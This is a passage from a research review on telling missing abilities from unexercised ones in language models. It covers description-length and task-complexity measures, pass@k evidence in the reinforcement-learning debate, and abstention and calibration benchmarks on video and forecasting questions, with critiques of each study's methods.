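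With elicitation, by contrast, EDL per example should fall from the start. Suppose a model can already do eight tasks and is unsure only which one the user wants. An example that fits just one of them supplies the log₂ 8 = 3 bits needed to identify the task, leaving little to learn from later examples. Donoway and colleagues also expect total EDL to be small relative to the improvement.

The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that these patterns distinguish elicitation from teaching in several model families. The best evidence is an experiment in which researchers first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experiment tested the same task with and without the underlying skill,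 a comparison that the password-locked models lacked.

The pattern is still easy to misread. In the toy model, a learner that already knew 90 of the 100 concepts would have a curve of the same shape at a tenth of the height. The rise would suggest teaching, but the small total would suggest elicitation. A researcher whose smallest training set had 500 examples would see only the falling part of the curve. Learning the answer format can also cause an early fall before the model starts to learn the task. MACAW, for instance, had to learn to write "tricky question", so a researcher measuring its EDL should separate that from learning to spot the false premise.

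EDL also depends on the training procedure. A lower learning rate makes a model improve more slowly, which raises its EDL even if it ends up equally good. EDL values are therefore comparable only between runs that use the same procedure, and no fixed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching in general.

### The shortest program that does the task

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, many abilities that seem to arise in post-training were already present but unexercised. But Zhou and colleagues didn't define the hypothesis's terms. Supporters cited how few examples a model needs to perform well, while critics cited tasks on which it keeps improving with more data.

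Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the claim precise by fixing a target score. The complexity of task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ on T using θ }

where P is a computer program. It might contain a prompt, some compressed examples to train the model on, or a small set of extra weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues try many programs and report the shortest they find. A short program shows that the model needed little to reach the score, but failing to find one doesn't show that it needed a lot.

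Some of the programs were very short. Before any adaptation, none of the three pre-trained models scored above 30% on a test of school maths problems. A 545-byte program (4,358 bits), most of it ordinary Python code, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

Reaching the best score usually took much longer programs. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for maths and 3 megabytes for following instructions. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving in maths until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, and in their conclusion Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the length needed as less than a kilobyte. They take this to mean that post-training makes it much easier to access what the model learned in pre-training.

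But this drop doesn't show that the ability was there before post-training. If post-training had taught the tasks from scratch, the new weights would contain the ability and a short program would still be enough. Both models' post-training data also included training examples for these two tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept could explain part of the drop. The programs for the pre-trained models are better evidence, and the 545-byte one is hard to explain unless Olmo3-32B could already do much of the maths.

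The figure of 6 gigabytes is probably an overestimate of how much SmolLM3 had to learn, because the program stored all of the model's weights, which take up about that much space. The compressed training data takes up only about 4 megabytes, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training should be far shorter.

A short program can also add an ability the model lacked. The rules of long division fit into a few hundred bytes, and a model that had never seen them might be able to follow them from a prompt. So program length measures how much someone has to add, which isn't quite the same as whether the model already had the ability.

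### Sampling the same question many times

Researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly instead of training it. Suppose a model detects a contradiction in 3% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence, because even after 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

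The test provides very little information about yes-or-no judgments, because a model can pass by guessing. A model that answers at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts at any question. Sampling a yes-or-no answer many times only estimates the probability of YES, which researchers can often read directly from the logits.

Open questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing, since the model has to say which two statements conflict. But a model might raise vague doubts in 3% of its replies whether or not anything is wrong, so the researcher also needs to measure the rate on matched controls without a conflict. Telling a rate of 3% from one of 1% takes nearly 800 attempts with a conflict and as many without, by the usual statistical standards.

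### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning abilities

Researchers have used repeated sampling mostly to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding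 new ones, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. On coding problems, a program has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by chance.

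Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer another kind of support. They derived a steering vector from a small post-trained model and its counterpart without post-training, then adapted it to a larger model that hadn't been post-trained. The larger model's maths score rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by its post-trained version.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) challenge Yue and colleagues' conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that a model with a one-in-eight success rate on a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts less varied, which can make it fail other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised the one-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256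 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Pass@256 fell even though some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the original model could solve but the trained one can't, because gains on other problems can offset these losses in the total.

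*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more directly that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. They explain this by multiplying the success rates of the steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), while one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes them 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

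Much of this disagreement is about what to call an ability, so both sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether training had added anything. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would probably fail 128 times in a row, and Wang and colleagues would say it lacked the ability. In 1,000 attempts, the same model would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, and if it did, Yue and colleagues would count the problem as within its reach. The experiment also does not show whether the models learned the single steps during training or could already do them.

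In practice, it matters whether anyone can recognise the one good attempt. A programmer can run 1,000 programs through a set of tests and keep the one that passes. Someone deciding whether to trust a medical trial has no such test, so a model that judges the trial well once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to them.

Reinforcement learning can probably do more when it brings in outside information. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit, which raised both the one-attempt score and pass@256. The teacher may have supplied what the model was missing. Yue and colleagues similarly found that training on a stronger model's solutions could extend what a model can solve.

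### Applying these measures to calibration and credulity

None of these papers uses excess description length or task complexity to study calibration or credulity. *Bits That Count* covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues come closest with e-SNLI, a supplementary dataset on whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. But e-SNLI tests whether a model can judge two sentences when asked to, not whether it notices a contradiction unprompted.

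For calibration, a researcher could train a model to predict whether its own answers are right and measure the EDL. Suppose the model always states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time. Encoding each grade then takes 1.42 bits on average, and learning to state 60% reduces this to 0.97. The model could learn this one number from a few examples, so the EDL would be low and the result would look like elicitation. But the model still couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researcher would do better to rescale the confidence first and measure only what the model learns beyond that.

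Credulity raises a similar problem, because learning to object to every question takes very few bits. The researcher therefore needs equal numbers of matched controls in the training and test data.

Task complexity would be low for any check that a sentence in the prompt can elicit. For example, "Check this for errors" takes 168 bits at 8 bits per character, and less when compressed. To measure whether a model recognises when a check is due, the test would have to score its responses to ordinary requests and penalise needless objections. If a short program still reached a high score, the model probably already had much of that ability.

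Pass@k doesn't apply to calibration, because no single answer can be calibrated. Repeated sampling still helps, because it gives the success rate that Yang and colleagues compare with a model's confidence. For credulity, researchers could count how often a model objects without being asked, both to flawed items and to their controls.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) most closely links the reinforcement-learning dispute to an epistemic ability. Bangera and Gupta followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school maths, and at each stage trained probes to detect mistakes they had planted in the reasoning. The model's one-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend. They conclude that the training made the model use its best reasoning more often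 without improving its internal representation of mistakes. But accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so there was little learning for the probes to detect. The share of problems the model solved within 256 attempts also rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues usually found that it fell.

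## Two studies that combine several tests

Each kind of test has a weakness that another kind might cover, so when several tests of the same failure agree, the result is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them. Two studies from August 2026 combined tests in this way. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether models report that a video doesn't show enough to answer a question. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, by the independent researcher Pranav Aggarwal, tested whether models decline to predict what nobody can predict.

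### Videos that don't show the answer

Pramono and colleagues used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of questions about videos for vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Each pair has a "control", which a careful viewer can answer, and a "void", which nobody can. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in the void video. In 500, the void video stops while a ball is still bouncing through pegs or dice are still tumbling, and the result depends on details of the motion too fine to see. The other 702 pairs keep the same video and change the question, for instance to "What is the weight of the red color?"

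The researchers score a model by

PECS = A × max(0, R − F)

where A is the share of controls it answers correctly, R is the share of voids on which it abstains, and F is the share of controls on which it abstains. A model with A = 0.7, R = 0.4 and F = 0.05 scores 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. A model that always abstains scores zero, and so does one that never abstains. Because of the first factor, a low score can also come from getting the physics wrong. The most accurate models answered 72% of the controls correctly, so even perfect abstention would have given them only 0.72.

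Under the default prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the 16 models, 0.292, and abstained on 49% of the voids. GPT-5 with medium reasoning abstained on 9%. Both models are now old.

The low scores partly reflect the prompt and the marking. The default prompt told the model that it was part of a robot and that accuracy and efficiency were critical, and it asked for a final answer without mentioning abstention. Three language models judged the replies and were instructed to count a hedged guess, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left", as an answer rather than an abstention. So a model could follow the prompt, express doubt and still fail the item.

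### Permission to say "I don't know"

A second prompt added one sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. Among the Gemini and Qwen models, which take video directly, abstention on voids rose by a median factor of 1.9. The median was 2.6 when the GPT-5 models, which receive separate frames, were included. The table shows five of the models under both prompts.

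| Model | Abstains on voids | Abstains on controls | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% | 0.064 → 0.400 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% | 0.079 → 0.101 |

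The sentence did much more than make Gemini 3.1 Pro abstain more often overall. If the model had only lowered its threshold until it abstained on 86% of the voids, it would also have abstained on about 29% of the controls, under the same bell-curve assumption as in the made-up contradiction test. It abstained on 4.9%. The same calculation predicts 15% for Gemma, which abstained on 25.6%, so the sentence seems to have made Gemma more cautious without making it any better at telling voids from controls. These estimates are rough because each row averages over four kinds of pair.

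Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of any model, at 0.568, which is still well short of 1. About two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the physics, since the model got only 71% of the controls right. The rest comes mostly from voids that it still answered.

The new prompt hardly raised abstention on some scenes. Pramono and colleagues give a breakdown from an earlier version of the benchmark, averaged over the models. When two balls entered a tunnel and the question was which came out first, abstention rose from 41% to 81%. It rose only from 0% to 3.8% when the question was whether a block would slide off, and from 1.3% to 6.6% for counting balls at the bottom of a pegboard. The researchers suggest that models have strong expectations about how scenes like the sliding block will end. If so, a model may not realise that anything is missing from the video. Permission to say "I don't know" can't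 fix such a failure to recognise the gap.

### Impossible questions and missing evidence

Models abstained much more often when the question was impossible than when the video lacked the evidence. On the scenes with pegs, dice and seesaws, Qwen3-VL Instruct rejected 82% of the impossible questions but abstained on only 13% of the videos that stopped early. For GPT-5 with medium reasoning, the rates were 14.6% and 0.1%. The typical model was about four times as likely to abstain on the impossible questions. The difference was smaller for the scenes with a wall, and slightly reversed for one Gemini model.

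Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "expressive, not perceptual", meaning that models detect the missing evidence but don't report it. This view doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of question. A model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without watching the video, and the results show that many models do so under the default prompt. A general reluctance to abstain should have affected both kinds of question, so at least part of the problem seems to be that models don't notice the video is incomplete.

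Some of the wrong answers suggest a missing ability and others an unexercised one. The researchers sampled about 100 from each of six models, and in 87 to 99% of them the model described something that the video didn't show. One reply describes an object that enters the frame after one second, hits a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounces back, none of which happens in the video. Such a reply contains no sign that the model noticed anything missing. But in 24% of the sampled failures of Qwen3-VL Think, a reasoning model, the written reasoning expressed doubt about the visual evidence and the model answered anyway. Its counterpart without extended reasoning abstained more often on several sets of questions. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, reasoning raised abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points.

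The researchers say that Qwen3-VL Think shows the most doubt and converts the smallest share of it into abstention. This is hard to judge from their sample, which contains only failures and so excludes every case where a model's doubt led it to abstain.

### Probing and steering the video models

Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B to see whether the model internally represents that evidence is missing. Probes trained and tested on the same set of pairs were perfect from the first layer, but this only shows that a video with a wall looks different from one without. The researchers therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. A probe trained on the scenes with a wall identified the impossible questions about dice and seesaws with an AUROC of 0.91. Those questions came with the same videos as their controls, so the probe can't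 have relied on the presence of a wall.

That was the best of 12 such transfers, and the worst was 0.57. All 12 figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers. On average, the probes did almost as well when the only voids included were ones the model had wrongly answered. So the activations often distinguished voids from controls even when the model's behaviour didn't. Probes of Gemma and LLaVA gave broadly similar results.

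A signal of this kind may not affect the model's confidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash made fewer errors when it answered only above a chosen confidence level. But after testing it on videos cut from 18 frames to 6, Ortiz concluded that this control was "not epistemic".

To get a steering vector, Pramono and colleagues subtracted the average activation on controls from the average on voids. They computed the vector on one set of pairs and applied it to another. Under the prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding it made Qwen3-VL 8B abstain on 54% of the controls instead of 11%, and subtracting it reduced abstention on voids from 67% to 32%. Under the default prompt, adding it raised abstention on controls only from 0% to 1%, but subtracting it still reduced abstention on voids from 10%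 to 4%.

The researchers interpret this as a gate at the model's output that blocks abstention until the prompt opens it. They argue that if the model were only biased towards answering, steering would have had at least some effect. But even strong steering might change almost no answers if the threshold were far enough from the typical margin, as it was in the small model that answered YES to every logic question. LLaVA showed no gate, since steering raised its abstention on controls from 13% to 50% under the default prompt, and Gemma was in between.

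The vectors also differed in how widely they worked. Vectors from scenes with a wall raised Qwen's abstention on controls to 75%. Vectors from scenes that stopped early worked on similar scenes but raised abstention on controls only to 15%. A visible wall may produce a general signal that evidence is missing, whereas a video that stops early looks normal.

In these experiments, the researchers added the vector on questions the model should answer and subtracted it on questions it should decline. The results show that the vector influences abstention, but both interventions made the model worse. The researchers didn't run the test that could show an unexercised ability, which is to add the same vector on every question.

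Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, came closer to this with an older vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6. They steered it towards abstention with one fixed rule that never used the correct answers. On one set of questions about images, correct abstentions rose from 33% to 50%, while correct answers to the answerable questions fell from 38% to 32%. Raising the score of the "Unanswerable" option lowered correct answers by about as much but raised correct abstentions only to 43%. Steering therefore did slightly more than move the threshold for abstaining. An instruction to abstain did far worse, because the model then answered only 6% of the answerable questions correctly.

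On a second benchmark, steering helped most when the question didn't fit the image or the options didn't fit the question. When the right option was missing, rejecting low-confidence answers worked better. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention.

### Predicting what nobody can predict

Aggarwal used questions whose answers nobody could know yet, whereas the evidence missing from the videos exists somewhere. The main experiment gave 12 leading models 40 stock-market cases and asked whether a price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. The prompt told the model to act as an analyst advising a client. The model could make a prediction with a probability, search the web, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable.

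| Data shown with the question | Cases in which models made a prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel listed figures that traders use, such as moving averages and measures of volatility. Models might have made more predictions because the panel contained a little real information, or only because it looked authoritative. To find out which, Aggarwal ran 24 new market cases with false panels. These had the same format and their numbers were consistent with each other, but every number came from a different date.

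Models made predictions in 37.6% of cases with the real panel, 36.8% with the false one and 24.5% at baseline. The baseline included a short panel with a price, a recent change and two indicators, although Aggarwal sometimes describes it as having no panel. The models couldn't have detected the false numbers, so believing them doesn't show that the models were credulous. Their mistake was treating any such data as a basis for predicting a coin flip.

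Individual models differed greatly from these averages. Three Claude models produced nearly all of the increase, making predictions in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four of the others never made a prediction and three nearly always did. A model's rate could also vary widely between sets of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 made predictions in 12.5% of the cases with a real panel in this set, but in 86% of a later set about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather.

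### Inability, changed belief and missing judgment

Aggarwal considers three explanations and rejects each. The first is that the models couldn't handle the panels. To test this, the later set included questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. Models answered almost all of these, and only one of 859 answers was wrong. This rules out confusion about the panel and a general inability to answer. But reading a number from a table is a different ability from recognising that an outcome is unpredictable, so this control provides little evidence about the ability that matters here.

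The second explanation is that the panel changed what the models believed. If it had made them confident that the price would rise, a prediction would at least have followed from that belief. On average, the models' stated probabilities were 4.7 points from 50% without data and 7.7 points from 50% with the full panel, a small change next to the 48-point rise in predictions. However, the prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to make a prediction, so the first average must come from about 31 answers and the second from about 260, partly from different models and cases. The comparison can't show what the models that declined believed, or whether the panel changed their beliefs.

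The predictions' closeness to 50% also raises a doubt about the headline figure. A 53% chance of a rise expresses almost complete uncertainty. If we count only predictions at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The predictions were still somewhat worse than always answering 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.25. But many of the models seem to have expressed their uncertainty by giving a probability near 50% instead of choosing the option to decline.

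The third explanation is that the models couldn't judge whether a question was predictable. Aggarwal tested this by telling them to classify the question before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they classified it as irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. After classifying a question this way, they made a prediction in only 4 of 910 cases, including those without data. The instruction reduced predictions with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2% and did no measurable harm on answerable questions. A placebo instruction of the same length, which told the models to be thorough and diligent, reduced predictions only to 47.6%.

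This is the best evidence in the study for an unexercised ability, though the instruction told the models to consider what they had been overlooking. In pilot runs, adding an explicit "UNKNOWABLE" option was enough to suppress the effect.

Aggarwal concludes that the models have the judgment but don't use it when deciding whether to act. However, they followed the judgment almost perfectly once they had made it, so it may be more accurate to say that they could judge predictability when asked but usually didn't otherwise. On this reading, they failed to recognise that the question needed evaluating.

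Another experiment gives some support to Aggarwal's version. Six open models reported how much of a predictive edge they thought they had, and this number separated answerable from unpredictable questions with an AUROC of 0.887. A cut-off on it classified 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. Of the predictions on unpredictable questions, 89% came from models that reported almost no edge. So these models had a usable estimate while making the decision, although the request for a number may have prompted them to form one.

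### Training a small model on dice and coins

Aggarwal then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 540 synthetic cases. Most were about dice, coins, jars and timers, and none were about markets or weather. Half of the unanswerable cases included a panel of useless indicators. Each of these was paired with a case whose panel did settle the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel. The training examples included written reasoning as well as the right decision.

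On the original 40 stock-market cases, the trained model made no predictions, whatever data it saw. With so few cases, its true rate of making predictions could still be as high as 8.8%. When it saw two prices, it chose to search the web instead of declining in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search can find a future price. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced this to one case.

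The training carried over to cryptocurrencies, sport and weather. Over six separate runs, the model declined unpredictable questions more often than answerable ones, by 62 to 100 percentage points depending on the run and the subject. It answered at least 99% of the answerable questions.

But the wording of the questions could explain this success. Every unpredictable question in these three subjects contained the word "will", and none of the answerable ones did. A model that declined every question containing "will" would have scored perfectly. Aggarwal therefore wrote 240 more questions that break this pattern. Some are about the future but answerable, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others are about the present but unanswerable, such as the result of a die that someone has rolled and covered. The trained model declined all of the unanswerable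 questions about the present and none of the answerable ones about the future.

This rules out the simplest shortcut. The model could still be relying on words like "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which often appear in the unanswerable questions, but it also declined the questions in the market panels, which contain no such words.

The improvement depended on the answer format. In the formats where it held up, the prompt gave the model room to write some reasoning, and the model always used it. In another format, which asked only for a decision and a probability inside a pair of tags, it wrote no reasoning at all. The difference between its declines on unpredictable and answerable questions then collapsed in some runs and survived in others:

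| Training run | Cryptocurrencies | Sport | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 54 | 4 | −8 |
| Second run | 83 | 100 | 88 |
| Third run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these runs, the model mostly ran a pointless web search instead of declining, and it seldom made predictions. A variant trained on 516 cases did worse. In one of its four runs, it made a prediction with a real probability on all 48 of the unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with the most data. The strict format also reduced accuracy on answerable questions from 89–99% to 46–78%. So the trained model seems to need to reason in writing to work out whether a question is answerable, much as the small logic model did better when it could reason at length. Aggarwal can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the questions, because the two varied together.

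Aggarwal argues that a system which 540 training examples can move from 54% to 0% "was never missing the concept", but the study did not measure that change in any one system. The 54% comes from 12 leading models and the 0% from a 3B model after training, and the study gives no score for the 3B model before training. That model may already have declined many of these questions, or it may have learned a new procedure from the worked examples. An earlier training run failed on prompts that offered a web search until Aggarwal included more examples of that kind, which suggests that the model was learning when to decline partly from the formats in its training examples.

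A further problem with the weather questions is that their panels included a forecast probability of rain ten days ahead, and such forecasts have some skill. A model that read "24%" and answered 24% may have been right to do so, but the scoring counts it as a failure. Weather showed the largest rise of the three later subjects, from 9% to 56%, and Aggarwal calls it the weakest of them. The study also has only one author, so no co-author could question design choices such as what counts as a prediction. However, Aggarwal released all the model outputs, so others can rescore them under a different rule.

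### Where the tests agree

The clearest result in both studies was that a single instruction in the prompt greatly improved the behaviour of leading models, with few false abstentions on the matched controls. Pramono and colleagues gave models permission to abstain, while Aggarwal made them classify the question first. Permission is the weaker hint, since a model still has to notice which videos are incomplete. The improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore good evidence that it could recognise many of these gaps but, without the instruction, either didn't do so or didn't report them.

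Probing can help decide between those two possibilities. Aggarwal's classification test shows only that models can make the judgment on request. The video probes found a related distinction in the activations on items the model went on to answer, which suggests that it sometimes registers a problem without reporting it. But this evidence comes from different models and a different failure, so it can't show whether the Claude models had registered that a market was unpredictable before they made predictions.

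For the video models, probing and prompting don't agree very well. Probes need open weights, and all three open models that the researchers probed gained little from permission to abstain. The gap between their abstention on voids and on controls grew by only 3 to 11 points, compared with about 53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose activations nobody outside Google can read. How much prompting helps can also depend on the set-up. In the sample used for steering, permission raised Qwen3-VL 8B's abstention on voids from 10% to 67%. After the researchers corrected errors in the benchmark and ran the model with different settings, permission raised it only from 28% to 39%.

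One explanation is that the open models have the ability but need a better prompt or some training to use it. Another is that their activations contain a trace of the missing evidence, but the models can't turn that trace into a decision. The steering results don't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers tested whether steering could cause and suppress abstention, not whether it could make abstention more accurate.

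Fine-tuning could test whether the model can learn to use the signal that the probes found. Pramono and colleagues leave training on void videos to future work, and Aggarwal trained a model without probing it. Someone could fine-tune Qwen3-VL 8B on a few dozen of the scenes with a wall, each with its control, and test it on the scenes that stop early. If it abstained on those and still answered their controls, it could probably learn to use the signal. If it abstained only when it saw a wall, the probe results would overestimate what the model can do.

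## Evidence that an ability is missing

Suppose someone ran that fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3-VL 8B, and the model still answered questions about scenes that stop early. The model might be unable to recognise that a video is incomplete, or the fine-tuning examples might have been too few or too narrow. A success would be easier to interpret, because a model that passes a test it can't pass by guessing or following a hint has the ability, even if it often fails elsewhere.

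A model can fail a task without lacking the ability being tested. One small logic model answered YES every time, even though its scores separated valid from invalid conclusions.

### How much a failed test should count

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it. Three tests would detect the ability, if it were there, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and they never give a false positive. All three fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability is now

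m / (1 + m)

where m is the chance that all three tests would miss an ability that is there.

If the tests fail independently, m is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, and the chance falls from 50% to about 2%. If the two weaker tests detect the ability only when the strongest one does, they add no evidence, so m is 0.2 and the chance falls only to about 17%.

Three wordings of a prompt that all demand an immediate answer are close to the second case, and repeated samples from a single prompt are even closer. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) argues that if a model keeps failing over several samples, it probably lacks the knowledge. This inference would have been wrong for the logic model, which would almost certainly have kept answering YES over another hundred samples.

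Researchers also have to estimate the detection rates. They can do this with planted abilities, such as those of the password-locked models, but natural abilities may be harder to bring out. If the true rates were half as high, m would be 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7, or 0.273. Even with independent tests, there would be a 21% chance that the model had the ability.

### What makes a verdict of absence stronger

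The best evidence that a model lacks an ability is a negative result from several tests that could each miss it for a different reason, such as prompting, probing and fine-tuning. Each test should also have detected a similar ability where researchers knew there was one.

Performance that rises with model size but hardly changes with the wording of the prompt also suggests a limit in the model, though it isn't conclusive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave Qwen2.5 models short lists of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models were better at judging whether a single word fitted the rule than at listing all the words that did. Both skills improved with size, but the gap between them was 0.34 at 3 billion weights and still 0.29 at 72 billion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap also persisted under four different prompts.

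The same models could write the rule as a short program almost perfectly, and running the program would produce the list, so their failure to assemble a complete set may not mean they lack the ability. Neither larger models nor different wording had closed the gap, but when Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, its gap was 0.259 without reasoning and 0.008 with it.

A known computational reason for the failure is stronger evidence. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. If a task needs more steps, no prompt can make the model do it in a single token. This may be why both the scores and the probe showed little on the longer ant paths. But the argument applies only to immediate answers, since a model that writes out intermediate results gets more steps.

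### Forecasting and calibration

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel gave five models 300 questions about events after their training data ended, and told them to be calibrated. Calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which reasoned at the greatest length. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse and that current training fails to develop the ability to be calibrated.

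Much of this result seems to come from a misunderstanding about which number to give. Models had to answer yes or no, then give their confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that puts an event's chance at 10% should answer no and write 10. If it instead gives its confidence in its own answer, it writes 90, which is scored as a confident prediction that the event will happen. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it almost certainly made this mistake.

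Nel also reports each model's average confidence in whichever outcome it rated more likely. Comparing this with the share of correct answers largely avoids the problem:

| Model | Published calibration error | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
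| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

All five models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The comparison also could not have shown that reasoning harms calibration, because the models come from five different companies. To test that, Nel would have had to run the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

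Claude's average gap is small, but its errors are larger at the extremes. Events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time, and events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time. Rescaling might correct these errors, so KalshiBench is weak evidence of a missing ability even in these models, which have all since been replaced.

### Estimating unfamiliar quantities

The evidence for a limit is better in numerical estimation. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probability distributions for 178 statistics that nobody is likely to have published, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' best guesses were roughly as accurate as an estimate based on data from five random people, companies or job postings in the relevant group.

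Renda and colleagues then varied how they asked two of the models, o4-mini and GPT-4o. They requested the distribution directly, as percentiles, or as a mean and standard deviation, and also changed the system prompt and either the reasoning effort or the randomness of the output. They report that none of this had "a consequential impact". *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same problem, describes the gains from different elicitation methods as modest. These variations are much alike, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

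Hobor and colleagues tested newer models on 400 similar questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a typical error of about 23%, compared with about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning had no consistent effect across models, but GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low reasoning effort to 39% at medium.

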